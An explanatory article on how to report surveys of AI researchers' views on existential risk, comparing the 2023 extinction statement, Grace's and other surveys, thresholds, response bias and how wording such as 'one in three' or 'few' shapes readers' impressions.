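# How to report that a minority of AI experts fears catastrophe

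## What it means to say that a minority of experts is alarmed

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous the technology could become. Some think that systems more capable than people could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Dangers on this scale are usually called existential risks. Many other researchers think such a catastrophe is unlikely, too far off to plan for, or a distraction from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the spread of false information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks, the technique behind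 today's AI.

Most people meet these estimates as a single sentence in a newspaper or policy briefing, such as "experts warn" or "only a minority of researchers worry". The sentence usually leaves out who was counted and what they had to say or do to count as worried, and whether it is true depends on both.

### The statement of May 2023

The best-known expression of the worry is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023) reported that day, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the chief executives of OpenAI,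 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed.

The statement is deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted a text that could unite experts who disagree about which dangers matter and what to do about them. He also wanted to correct a belief, common even inside the field, that there are only "a handful of doomers". The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so it can be signed by someone who expects disaster within ten years or by someone who sees a 1% chance of it over the next century and thinks that is far too much risk.

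Two days after the statement came out, one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought governments could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". His case shows that a person can sign without believing the danger is high, though nobody knows how many others did so.

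The Center for AI Safety labels each signatory on its list either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure". The notable figures include a congressman, a constitutional lawyer and a climate campaigner, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so a count of all the names is not a count of AI experts. The center did check by email or personal contact that the signatories were real, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). But a list of this kind can't show what share of the people who saw the text signed it. The text went first to a few prominent researchers and spread from them to the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed, and the list doesn't record who saw it and declined.

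### Two ways to get it wrong

A writer who reports on this disagreement can overstate agreement by implying that experts as a group expect or fear catastrophe. The main cause is writing "experts" without indicating how many. Schneier collected headlines about the 2023 statement, including the BBC's, in which "experts warn" that AI could lead to extinction. Some experts had warned of this, but the headline doesn't indicate whether they were nearly all of the field or a small part of it, and many readers will assume the larger share. Reports on surveys can make the same mistake. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that in early January 2024, news outlets told readers, in various wordings, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The respondents had no such shared estimate, since half gave 5% or more, the rest gave less, and their answers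 varied widely.

The opposite error is to report that most experts are unworried and to treat this as showing that there is nothing to worry about. In an early example from 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article under a headline denying that experts consider superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human ability) a threat to humanity. Etzioni had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence. Most answered that it was more than 25 years away. He treated that as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of them saw a threat.

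The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the danger, had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning treated Russell's answer as evidence against Russell's own opinion. Dafoe and Russell added that one could use the same logic to dismiss the catastrophic risks of climate change because they lie decades ahead. Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk need data and that his article had supplied some. He was right to ask for data, but his own data concerned timing, and a person can think a danger is both distant and grave.

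Russell's case is the reverse of Schneier's. Schneier signed an extinction warning that he does not believe, and Russell was counted among the unworried. In both cases somebody took an answer to one question as the answer to another.

### Four claims that sound alike

The phrase "some experts are alarmed about AI catastrophe" can stand for at least four separate claims.

Saying that a minority of experts is alarmed can mean that a minority thinks catastrophe is likely. In ordinary English, "likely" means a probability above 50%. This strict definition excludes a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, even though she may find that chance appalling.

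It can also mean that a share of experts gives catastrophe at least a stated probability, such as 10%. Whoever reports this threshold share has to choose the threshold, and nothing in the experts' answers makes 10% a more natural choice than 5% or 20%.

It can also mean that a share of experts ranks catastrophe as the top worry. A top-worry question makes each worry compete with all the others. If every researcher ranked extinction second, the share naming it as the top worry would be zero. The format keeps shares low even when respondents get several choices. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick three areas of concern from a list of 24. If the picks were spread evenly, 12.5% of respondents would pick each area. An area picked by 20% would therefore be more popular than average, but "only 20% are concerned about it" would make it sound neglected.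 The question also covered only harm over the five years to 2030, so it leaves out experts whose fears concern a later period.

Researchers who rank extinction below other worries may still worry about it. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, believe to be the largest survey of its kind. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". If her evidence is what researchers named as their leading worries, it doesn't fully support that answer. It supports the claim that other worries come first for most researchers, which matters a good deal to people deciding where to direct money and attention, but it doesn't show how many researchers also worry about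 extinction.

Finally, the phrase can mean that a number of people signed a statement. Someone who signed may still rank other dangers higher. Schneier signed the 2023 statement and also endorsed a reply to it, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which argues that more urgent risks deserve more weight, above all the risk that those who control AI will use it to gather wealth and power.

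Signing a statement is like answering yes to an agreement question, which asks respondents whether they accept a given sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes surveys that put the exact words of the 2023 statement to American voters and Harvard students in this way. Such a survey shows what share of respondents agree, which a list of signatures can't, but it doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is. Respondents can also agree with two statements that only seem to contradict each other. For example, an AI expert could reasonably answer yes both when Field asked whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and when he asked whether people generally overstate those risks.

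### A hundred imagined researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Each writes down the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, names the AI-related harm that worries them most, and decides whether to sign a one-sentence statement like the one from 2023. The numbers below are invented.

| Probability given to catastrophe | Researchers | Of these, name it as top worry | Of these, sign the statement |
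|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 10% | 25 | 1 | 8 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 1% | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 8 | 25 |

Four reporters could describe the same 100 AI researchers on the same day and accurately give different figures for how many are alarmed. One could report that 5% think catastrophe is likely, another that 40% see at least a one-in-ten chance of it, a third that 8% name it as their top worry, and a fourth that 25 have signed a warning about extinction.

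The groups overlap less than one might expect. Of the 25 who signed, 21 think catastrophe unlikely. Of the 40 who give it at least a 10% chance, 20 did not sign and 32 named something else as their top worry, perhaps surveillance or lost jobs, because they see those harms as more certain or closer.

Ninety-five of the 100 researchers in the table think catastrophe unlikely, but 35 of those 95 give it at least a 10% chance. A writer could mislead readers by truthfully reporting that most experts in this field think catastrophe unlikely, because it doesn't follow that most are unworried.

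### Medians, means and thresholds

To summarize a group's answers in one number, people usually use the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. In the table it is 5%, but only 20 of the 100 researchers gave that figure, so writing that "researchers think the chance is 5%" would misdescribe the other 80.

The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by the number of people, here 890 divided by 100, or 8.9%. A few very high answers raise the mean but barely change the median. Without the five researchers who said 60%, the mean drops to 6.2% and the median stays at 5%.

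A threshold share counts the people whose estimates are at or above a chosen line instead of averaging all the estimates, so the result depends on where the line is. In the imagined field, 40 researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, which is a minority, and 60 give it at least 5%, which is a majority. The difference is the 20 researchers who answered 5%, who are counted only when the line is at 5%.

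*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to give probabilities for the long-run effect on humanity. On that question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 58% gave it at least a 5% chance. The same result can support "a minority of AI researchers" or "most AI researchers", depending on the threshold. A writer who uses the phrase "alarmed minority" therefore needs to state each time which group was surveyed and what counted as alarm, such as giving at least a 10% chance, signing a statement, or putting catastrophe first.

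### Who answered

Everyone in the imagined field answers, but in a real survey most of the invited researchers may ignore the email. If the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, the result is distorted, which is called non-response bias. Suppose that half of the 40 researchers at or above the 10% line reply, but only a quarter of the other 60 do. The survey then has 35 respondents, 20 of them at or above the line, so the measured share is 57% when the true share is 40%. Swapping the two reply rates biases the result the other way, to 25%.

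Whether a low response rate distorts the results depends on why people didn't respond. Scientific American spoke to two researchers whom Grace and colleagues had invited but who did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from the perspective of people who already fear catastrophe. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate alarm. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. That habit has no obvious connection to views on extinction, although Mitchell suspected that it leaves such surveys with more junior respondents. Grace and colleagues tried to keep opinion from affecting who took part by paying respondents and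 revealing little about the subject beforehand. When they checked for bias, they found none that would change the results much.

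## How many AI researchers are alarmed, and by what test

Recent surveys have found that anywhere from about 3% to about half of AI researchers are alarmed. The low figure comes from asking researchers what worries them most about AI, and the high one from asking how probable a catastrophe is. Surveys that used other tests mostly got results in between.

### Asking for a probability

Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 she and her colleagues wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could find contact details for who had published at six leading AI research venues the year before. They received 2,778 responses and put the response rate at 15%.

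Almost every respondent was asked about extreme outcomes twice. One question asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outdo human workers at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. The same question had produced a median of 2% in 2019, when 524 of 2,652 invited researchers took part in the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

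The other question in the 2023 survey asked more directly about extinction, and Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. Grace gives the wording in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the surveys. The basic version asked how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so respondents could include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The second version narrowed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third kept the broad cause but limited the period to the next 100 years.

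| Version | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-related cause, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any AI-related cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Taken literally, the first two rows are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all the ways combined. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each version went to different people, and a gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. Naming a cause in the question may also have made a disaster easier to imagine. Either way, a writer shouldn't give much weight to a difference of a few points between questions like these.

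In their summary, Grace and colleagues define these shares as people who gave "at least" 10%, but in their results they write "greater than" 10%. The difference matters because 10% is a natural round number to choose. For the second version of the question, "at least" must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, and it was not.

Grace ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, her team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, using the same six venues. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at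 least 25%. The mean was 18%. The median on the basic version was 10%, up from 5% the year before.

The alarmed group may not be a minority by this test. With 1,489 answers, sampling error alone is about two and a half points in either direction, so the survey can't show whether slightly more or slightly fewer than half of such researchers meet the test. The 51% should be compared with the 41% to 51% from the three versions in 2023, not with the 38%, which came from the question with five outcomes.

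The researchers above the threshold also differ in their opinions. In 2023, answers to the basic version of the question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

### Asking whether a catastrophe is plausible

In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers can process human language. Of a target population of 6,323, 327 people (about 5%) took part. Michael and colleagues asked them whether they agreed that it is plausible that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could lead, this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

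This event is broader than extinction, since many people might survive a nuclear war, but narrower in that the harm has to come from decisions made by AI systems, which seems to exclude a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. "Plausible" also has no number attached, so two researchers who both put the chance at 2% could answer differently if only one of them thinks 2% is high enough to take seriously.

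The share of AI researchers who count as alarmed can depend heavily on the question, even within one small poll. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. But only 9.7% of the same respondents expected AI's overall long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, and nearly half expected it to be good. The alarmed share is therefore 64% or 10%, depending on which answer a reporter uses, and both figures are rough because the sample is so small.

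Researchers who are optimistic about AI overall may still see serious danger. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the polling firm The Generation Lab, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% were pessimistic. In Grace's 2023 survey, 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

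### Asking what worries researchers most

The 3% figure comes from a University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the 3,718 answers. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend and keeping them under human direction. Counting both groups as alarmed still gives only about 7%.

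One question in Grace's surveys helps to explain why this is so far below her own results. Respondents rate how much concern each of several scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and they can rate more than one highly. In December 2024, Portfolio reports, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of AI being used to manipulate public opinion. For two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. If researchers like these had to name a single worry, many who take uncontrolled AI seriously would probably name something else.

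The rating question has its own weakness. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Still, the responses show that the 3% and the 51% can both be accurate, as Portfolio also concludes.

Grace has also criticised the London survey's methods. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4% and objects that the survey team chose whom to invite in a way outsiders can't check, apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys, and don't seem to have measured non-response bias. Grace is comparing a rival survey with her own, but a 4% response rate is a real weakness. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. Even if people who name existential risk as their top worry were three times as common among all the invited researchers as among respondents, their share would still be only about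 10%.

### Smaller catastrophes and other experts

Some much-quoted figures concern a different event or a different group of experts. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Fifteen specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75%. The question left out futures in which humanity survives but is disempowered, which may be one reason the AI experts' median was lower than those in Grace's surveys. The group of AI experts was also small, and the margin of error on its 3% median runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

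The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI and checks their accuracy over time, used a wider definition. In May and June 2026 it asked its expert panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who gave those two answers would have an overall estimate between them, depending on how fast she expects progress to be. Reporting only the 10% would leave out the assumption of rapid progress. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes the institute's polling as the best attempt its writers know of to predict such things.

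"Catastrophe" can also mean something much less severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, if business continues as usual, experts see a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of the 24 risks they considered. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a wave of cyberattacks could cause such losses without killing anyone. Without those definitions, the result sounds far more alarming than anything in Grace's surveys, and a journalist who put it beside an extinction estimate would make the two groups of experts seem to disagree about the same thing.

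### Who answers

Some samples overrepresent alarmed people, by design or by accident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard University where researchers asked the audience a version of Grace's basic question before the talks began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, probably in part because these people had chosen to attend. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them put the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Interviews like these can show what some insiders think and why, but not what share of insiders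 agree.

Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part, even though Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying respondents, keeping the invitation vague and writing to every researcher individually. AI Impacts replies that about 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who left or skipped the question had been among the least concerned. The group's reputation is also unlikely to have attracted worried researchers, since the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in the 2016 survey, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers invited to that survey responded, or 21%.

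Her most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they fear AI. Only about 10% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest of theirs.

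This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were especially likely to take the survey. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that sceptics stayed away, because someone who finds the whole topic silly may have both thought little about it and declined to take part. Thomas Dietterich did decline for a reason connected to his opinions. In 2024 Grace's team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including long-term risks drawing attention away from existing problems.

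Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as a tenth of non-respondents skipped the survey because of their opinions. If a tenth did, and all of them put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, the share giving at least a 10% chance on the basic version in 2023 would fall from 47% to about 43%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. For the share to fall to 20%, about two thirds of all non-respondents would have to be sceptics who skipped the survey because of their opinions. A bias of that size isn't impossible with a response rate of 15%, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

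Other gaps in the sample bias the results in different directions. In 2023 women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme results, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also responded less often, but they gave extinction or disempowerment higher probabilities. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which Grace draws her list. Their views may differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Still, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe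 and urgent risks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that expert surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This could raise or lower the share of respondents who are alarmed, because a researcher who expects very capable machines soon might look forward to them, fear them, or both.

### Leading questions and vague scenarios

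A survey can also lead its respondents just by mentioning extinction. Dietterich declined partly for this kind of reason. Grace replies that her team tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them, and that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as false information before the survey mentioned extinction. Her team also used several wordings to see whether the answers would change.

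On some subjects, the answers changed a great deal with the wording of the question. In 2023 respondents collectively gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The answers about extinction were much steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% in every version. But every version mentioned extinction, so we can't tell from them what researchers would have said without the prompt. The open question in the London survey comes closer to testing that. Few researchers mentioned extinction in their answers, though the question was only about their greatest worry.

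Other critics object that the scenarios are too vague for a probability to mean much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong, and that extinction forecasts fail this test. In the same article, Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, questioned one proposed route to extinction, an engineered virus. He said that making one takes many delicate steps in the right order, and a single mistake can ruin the result.

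These are good reasons to doubt that anybody knows the probability of extinction. They matter less to how many researchers are alarmed, because a researcher can be seriously worried about something she can't describe in detail. But Grace concedes that it isn't clear what the respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave. Some wrote in other dangers. A headline that shortens "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction" may therefore misdescribe what many of them meant.

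### Whether "5%" means 5%

People who rarely use probabilities may write 5% when they mean only that something is very unlikely. For example, Karger and colleagues showed some college graduates the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower than other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million, which is about the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

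Grace answers that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. She also asks what the many answers of 10% or 50% would mean if 5% really meant less than 1%. She knows of only one study that found the effect, and it is unclear whether seeing the examples makes people's estimates more accurate. AI researchers may also be less easily swayed because they have more training with numbers.

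Grace's argument about rounding is convincing, but some respondents may have had no settled number before they were asked and produced one to fit the question. She recommends treating the figures as rough estimates. The share of respondents who reach a threshold is therefore better evidence of how many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

### The shares side by side

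The table lists the surveys that reported a share of researchers, from lowest result to highest. It leaves out the forecasting studies, which reported medians.

| Type of question | Survey | Test for being alarmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top worry, in own words | O'Donovan and colleagues | Named existential risk | 3.4% |
| Expected overall effect | Cybernews, October 2026, in Playtech | Expected an extremely negative long-term effect | 9.7% |
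| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Grace, December 2024, in Portfolio | Gave at least 25% | 26% |
| Agreement with a sentence | Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Agreed that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% |
| Probabilities for five outcomes | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 38% |
| Concern about separate scenarios | Grace, December 2024, in Portfolio | Substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with the wrong goals | 43% and 46% |
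| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Gave at least 10%, in three versions | 41%, 47% and 51% |
| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Grace, December 2024, in Portfolio | Gave at least 10%, three versions combined | 51% |
| Probabilities for five outcomes | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Gave "extremely bad" at least 5% | 58% |
| Plausibility of a major risk | Cybernews, October 2026, in Playtech | Called a major risk from self-improving AI within five years very or somewhat plausible | 64% |

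## Putting the share into numbers and words

Readers can interpret the same accurate figure quite differently depending on how a reporter words it. One such figure is the 2022 finding that 36% of the computational linguists surveyed agreed it is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

That 36% includes everyone who chose "agree" or "weakly agree", as Michael, Holtzman and colleagues explain in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). (NLP is natural language processing, another name for the field.) They offered no neutral option and told respondents to choose a "weakly" answer if they leaned even slightly to one side. The percentage excludes the respondents, less than a fifth of the total, who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to say. The 36% therefore represents between 94 and 118 people, some of whom agreed only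 slightly.

### Six ways to write 36%

| Wording | What it keeps | What it loses or implies |
|---|---|---|
| "36% agreed it is plausible" | The figure and what people agreed with | Looks more exact than a sample of about 300 allows |
| "One in three" | The rough size | Rounds down by nearly three points, and the format may make the share feel larger |
| "More than a third" | That the share is above 33% | Gives no upper limit and suggests that the share is surprisingly large |
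| "A significant minority" | That the share is below half | Hides the size and adds a judgement that it matters |
| "Some experts" | That such people exist | Would be equally true of 2% or 98% |
| "Most researchers disagree" | That the majority is on the other side | Hides the size of the minority, and can suggest that the majority sees no danger |

With around 300 answers, sampling error alone is more than five points in either direction. "More than a third" is true of the respondents, but the share in the whole field could be 31% even if the sample were random. Michael and colleagues write "about a third" with the figure in brackets, which is hard to improve on.

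"Most researchers disagree" is also accurate, since 64% did. But some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder sentence. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, because people choose how to build and use it. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% is an underestimate of how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. That seems right for harm in general, but these objections don't show that more than 36% think a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible.

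### "One in three" and the 1-in-X effect

"One in three" is easy to picture, and journalists like it. But psychologists have found that people tend to judge a risk as higher when it is written as "1 in X" than when the same risk is written with larger numbers. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, by Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, reported seven experiments on ratios such as 1 in 200 and 5 in 1,000.

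The effect turned out to be real but smaller than it first seemed. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, and three of them gave no statistically significant result. They then combined their data with those of Pighin's team, which made 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. Across all of these, the "1 in X" format raised people's judgements by 0.42 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. (A standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average.)

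A later set of experiments included a risk of 1 in 3, which is closer to the 36%. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, asked 975 people to imagine trips abroad and judge the risk of catching a disease. Some read that the risk of Lyme disease in Slovakia was "1 in 3", and others read "13 in 39". The "1 in X" format raised people's ratings by 0.63 standard deviations when they answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but by only 0.19 when they answered with numbers. People overestimated the risks in both formats, by an average of 6.0 percentage points with "1 in X" and 3.5 points with the larger numbers. Those who were good with numbers were more accurate overall, but the format affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

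The effect can also change decisions about real money. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave participants £1 and let them choose between losing 5 pence for certain and taking a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people took the gamble when the chance was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The difference disappeared when the certain loss rose to 7 pence, which made the gamble clearly the better choice. The format may therefore matter most to people who are nearly undecided.

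Most of these experiments compared one ratio with another, but a reporter is more likely to be choosing between a ratio and a percentage. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* compared the two. People perceived the same risk as 11 points higher when it was written as "x in 100" than when it was written as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The experiments only tested risks of up to 20%, so we don't know whether the gap is as large at 36%.

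All this evidence concerns the chance of an event, usually one that would affect the reader. "One in three researchers" describes the make-up of a group, so the effect could be weaker. If it is as large as in the 2018 experiments, it would add about two and a half percentage points to a reader's impression of the share. Rounding 36% down to one in three takes off nearly three points, so the two errors might roughly cancel out.

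### Ratio bias and large head counts

Another well-known effect, ratio bias, seems to contradict the 1-in-X effect. In a classic experiment that Pighin and colleagues describe, people could win by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two trays. One tray might hold 3 red beans out of 10 and the other 30 out of 100, so the chance was the same, but people tended to prefer the tray with more red beans. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the number of red beans than to the total.

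Sirota and colleagues note that ratio bias usually appears when people compare two ratios side by side, while the 1-in-X effect usually appears when they see one ratio alone. That may explain much of the conflict, but nobody has established exactly when each effect is stronger. Advice to communicators conflicts too. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* reports the finding that "1 in 10" makes an event seem less likely than the same ratio written with larger numbers, which is the opposite of the 1-in-X effect. It also recommends using the same denominator throughout, which helps whichever effect is stronger. Readers can compare the two shares more easily in "Of every 100 respondents, 36 agreed and 64 disagreed" than in "one in three agreed and 64% disagreed".

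Ratio bias is a reason to be careful with head counts without a total. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed a claim about extinction to "over 1,500" researchers. The number is about right, since it is 58% of the roughly 2,700 people who answered that question in Grace's 2023 survey. But a reader who doesn't know the total can't tell whether 1,500 is most of the respondents or a small share. Reported the same way, the 36% from 2022 would become "about 100 researchers", which sounds like very few. The two counts differ mostly because one team reached many more people than the other.

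### "Few", "a few" and "only"

A writer can report the same result as "36% agreed" or "64% disagreed", and readers may respond differently. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* describes experiments in which people learned how often other teams had managed to repeat a scientific finding. People's attitudes depended partly on whether the experimenters described the rate positively or negatively. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review of research on health information by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, found that the "1 in X" format and describing an outcome as a gain or a loss both change how people perceive and feel about its probability. The evidence that such choices change people's behaviour is much weaker.

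"Few" and "a few" can describe the same number of people, but they can also direct attention to different parts of a group. The psychologists Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford gave people the beginning of a story, such as "Few of the fans went to the match", and asked them to continue it with a sentence starting with "They". After "few", people tended to write about the fans who stayed away, often explaining why. After "a few", they wrote about the fans who went. So "few researchers think a catastrophe is plausible" prepares readers to hear why most don't, while "a few researchers" prepares them to hear from those who do. Neither phrase suits a share as large as 36%.

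"Only" probably makes a number sound small, as "few" does. Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* reported that "more than a third" of respondents agreed with the statement about catastrophe and that, despite these concerns, "only 41%" thought AI should be regulated. It used "only" for the larger share. A writer who wanted the opposite effect could have written that only 36% found a catastrophe plausible while more than two fifths wanted regulation.

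### What "a significant minority" leaves open

Communicators sometimes choose words because they worry that readers won't understand numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on how people interpret probability words such as "rare" and "common". Such words can lead readers to overestimate a probability. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials on written information about side effects and found that people thought a side effect more likely when they read its probability in words rather than as a number.

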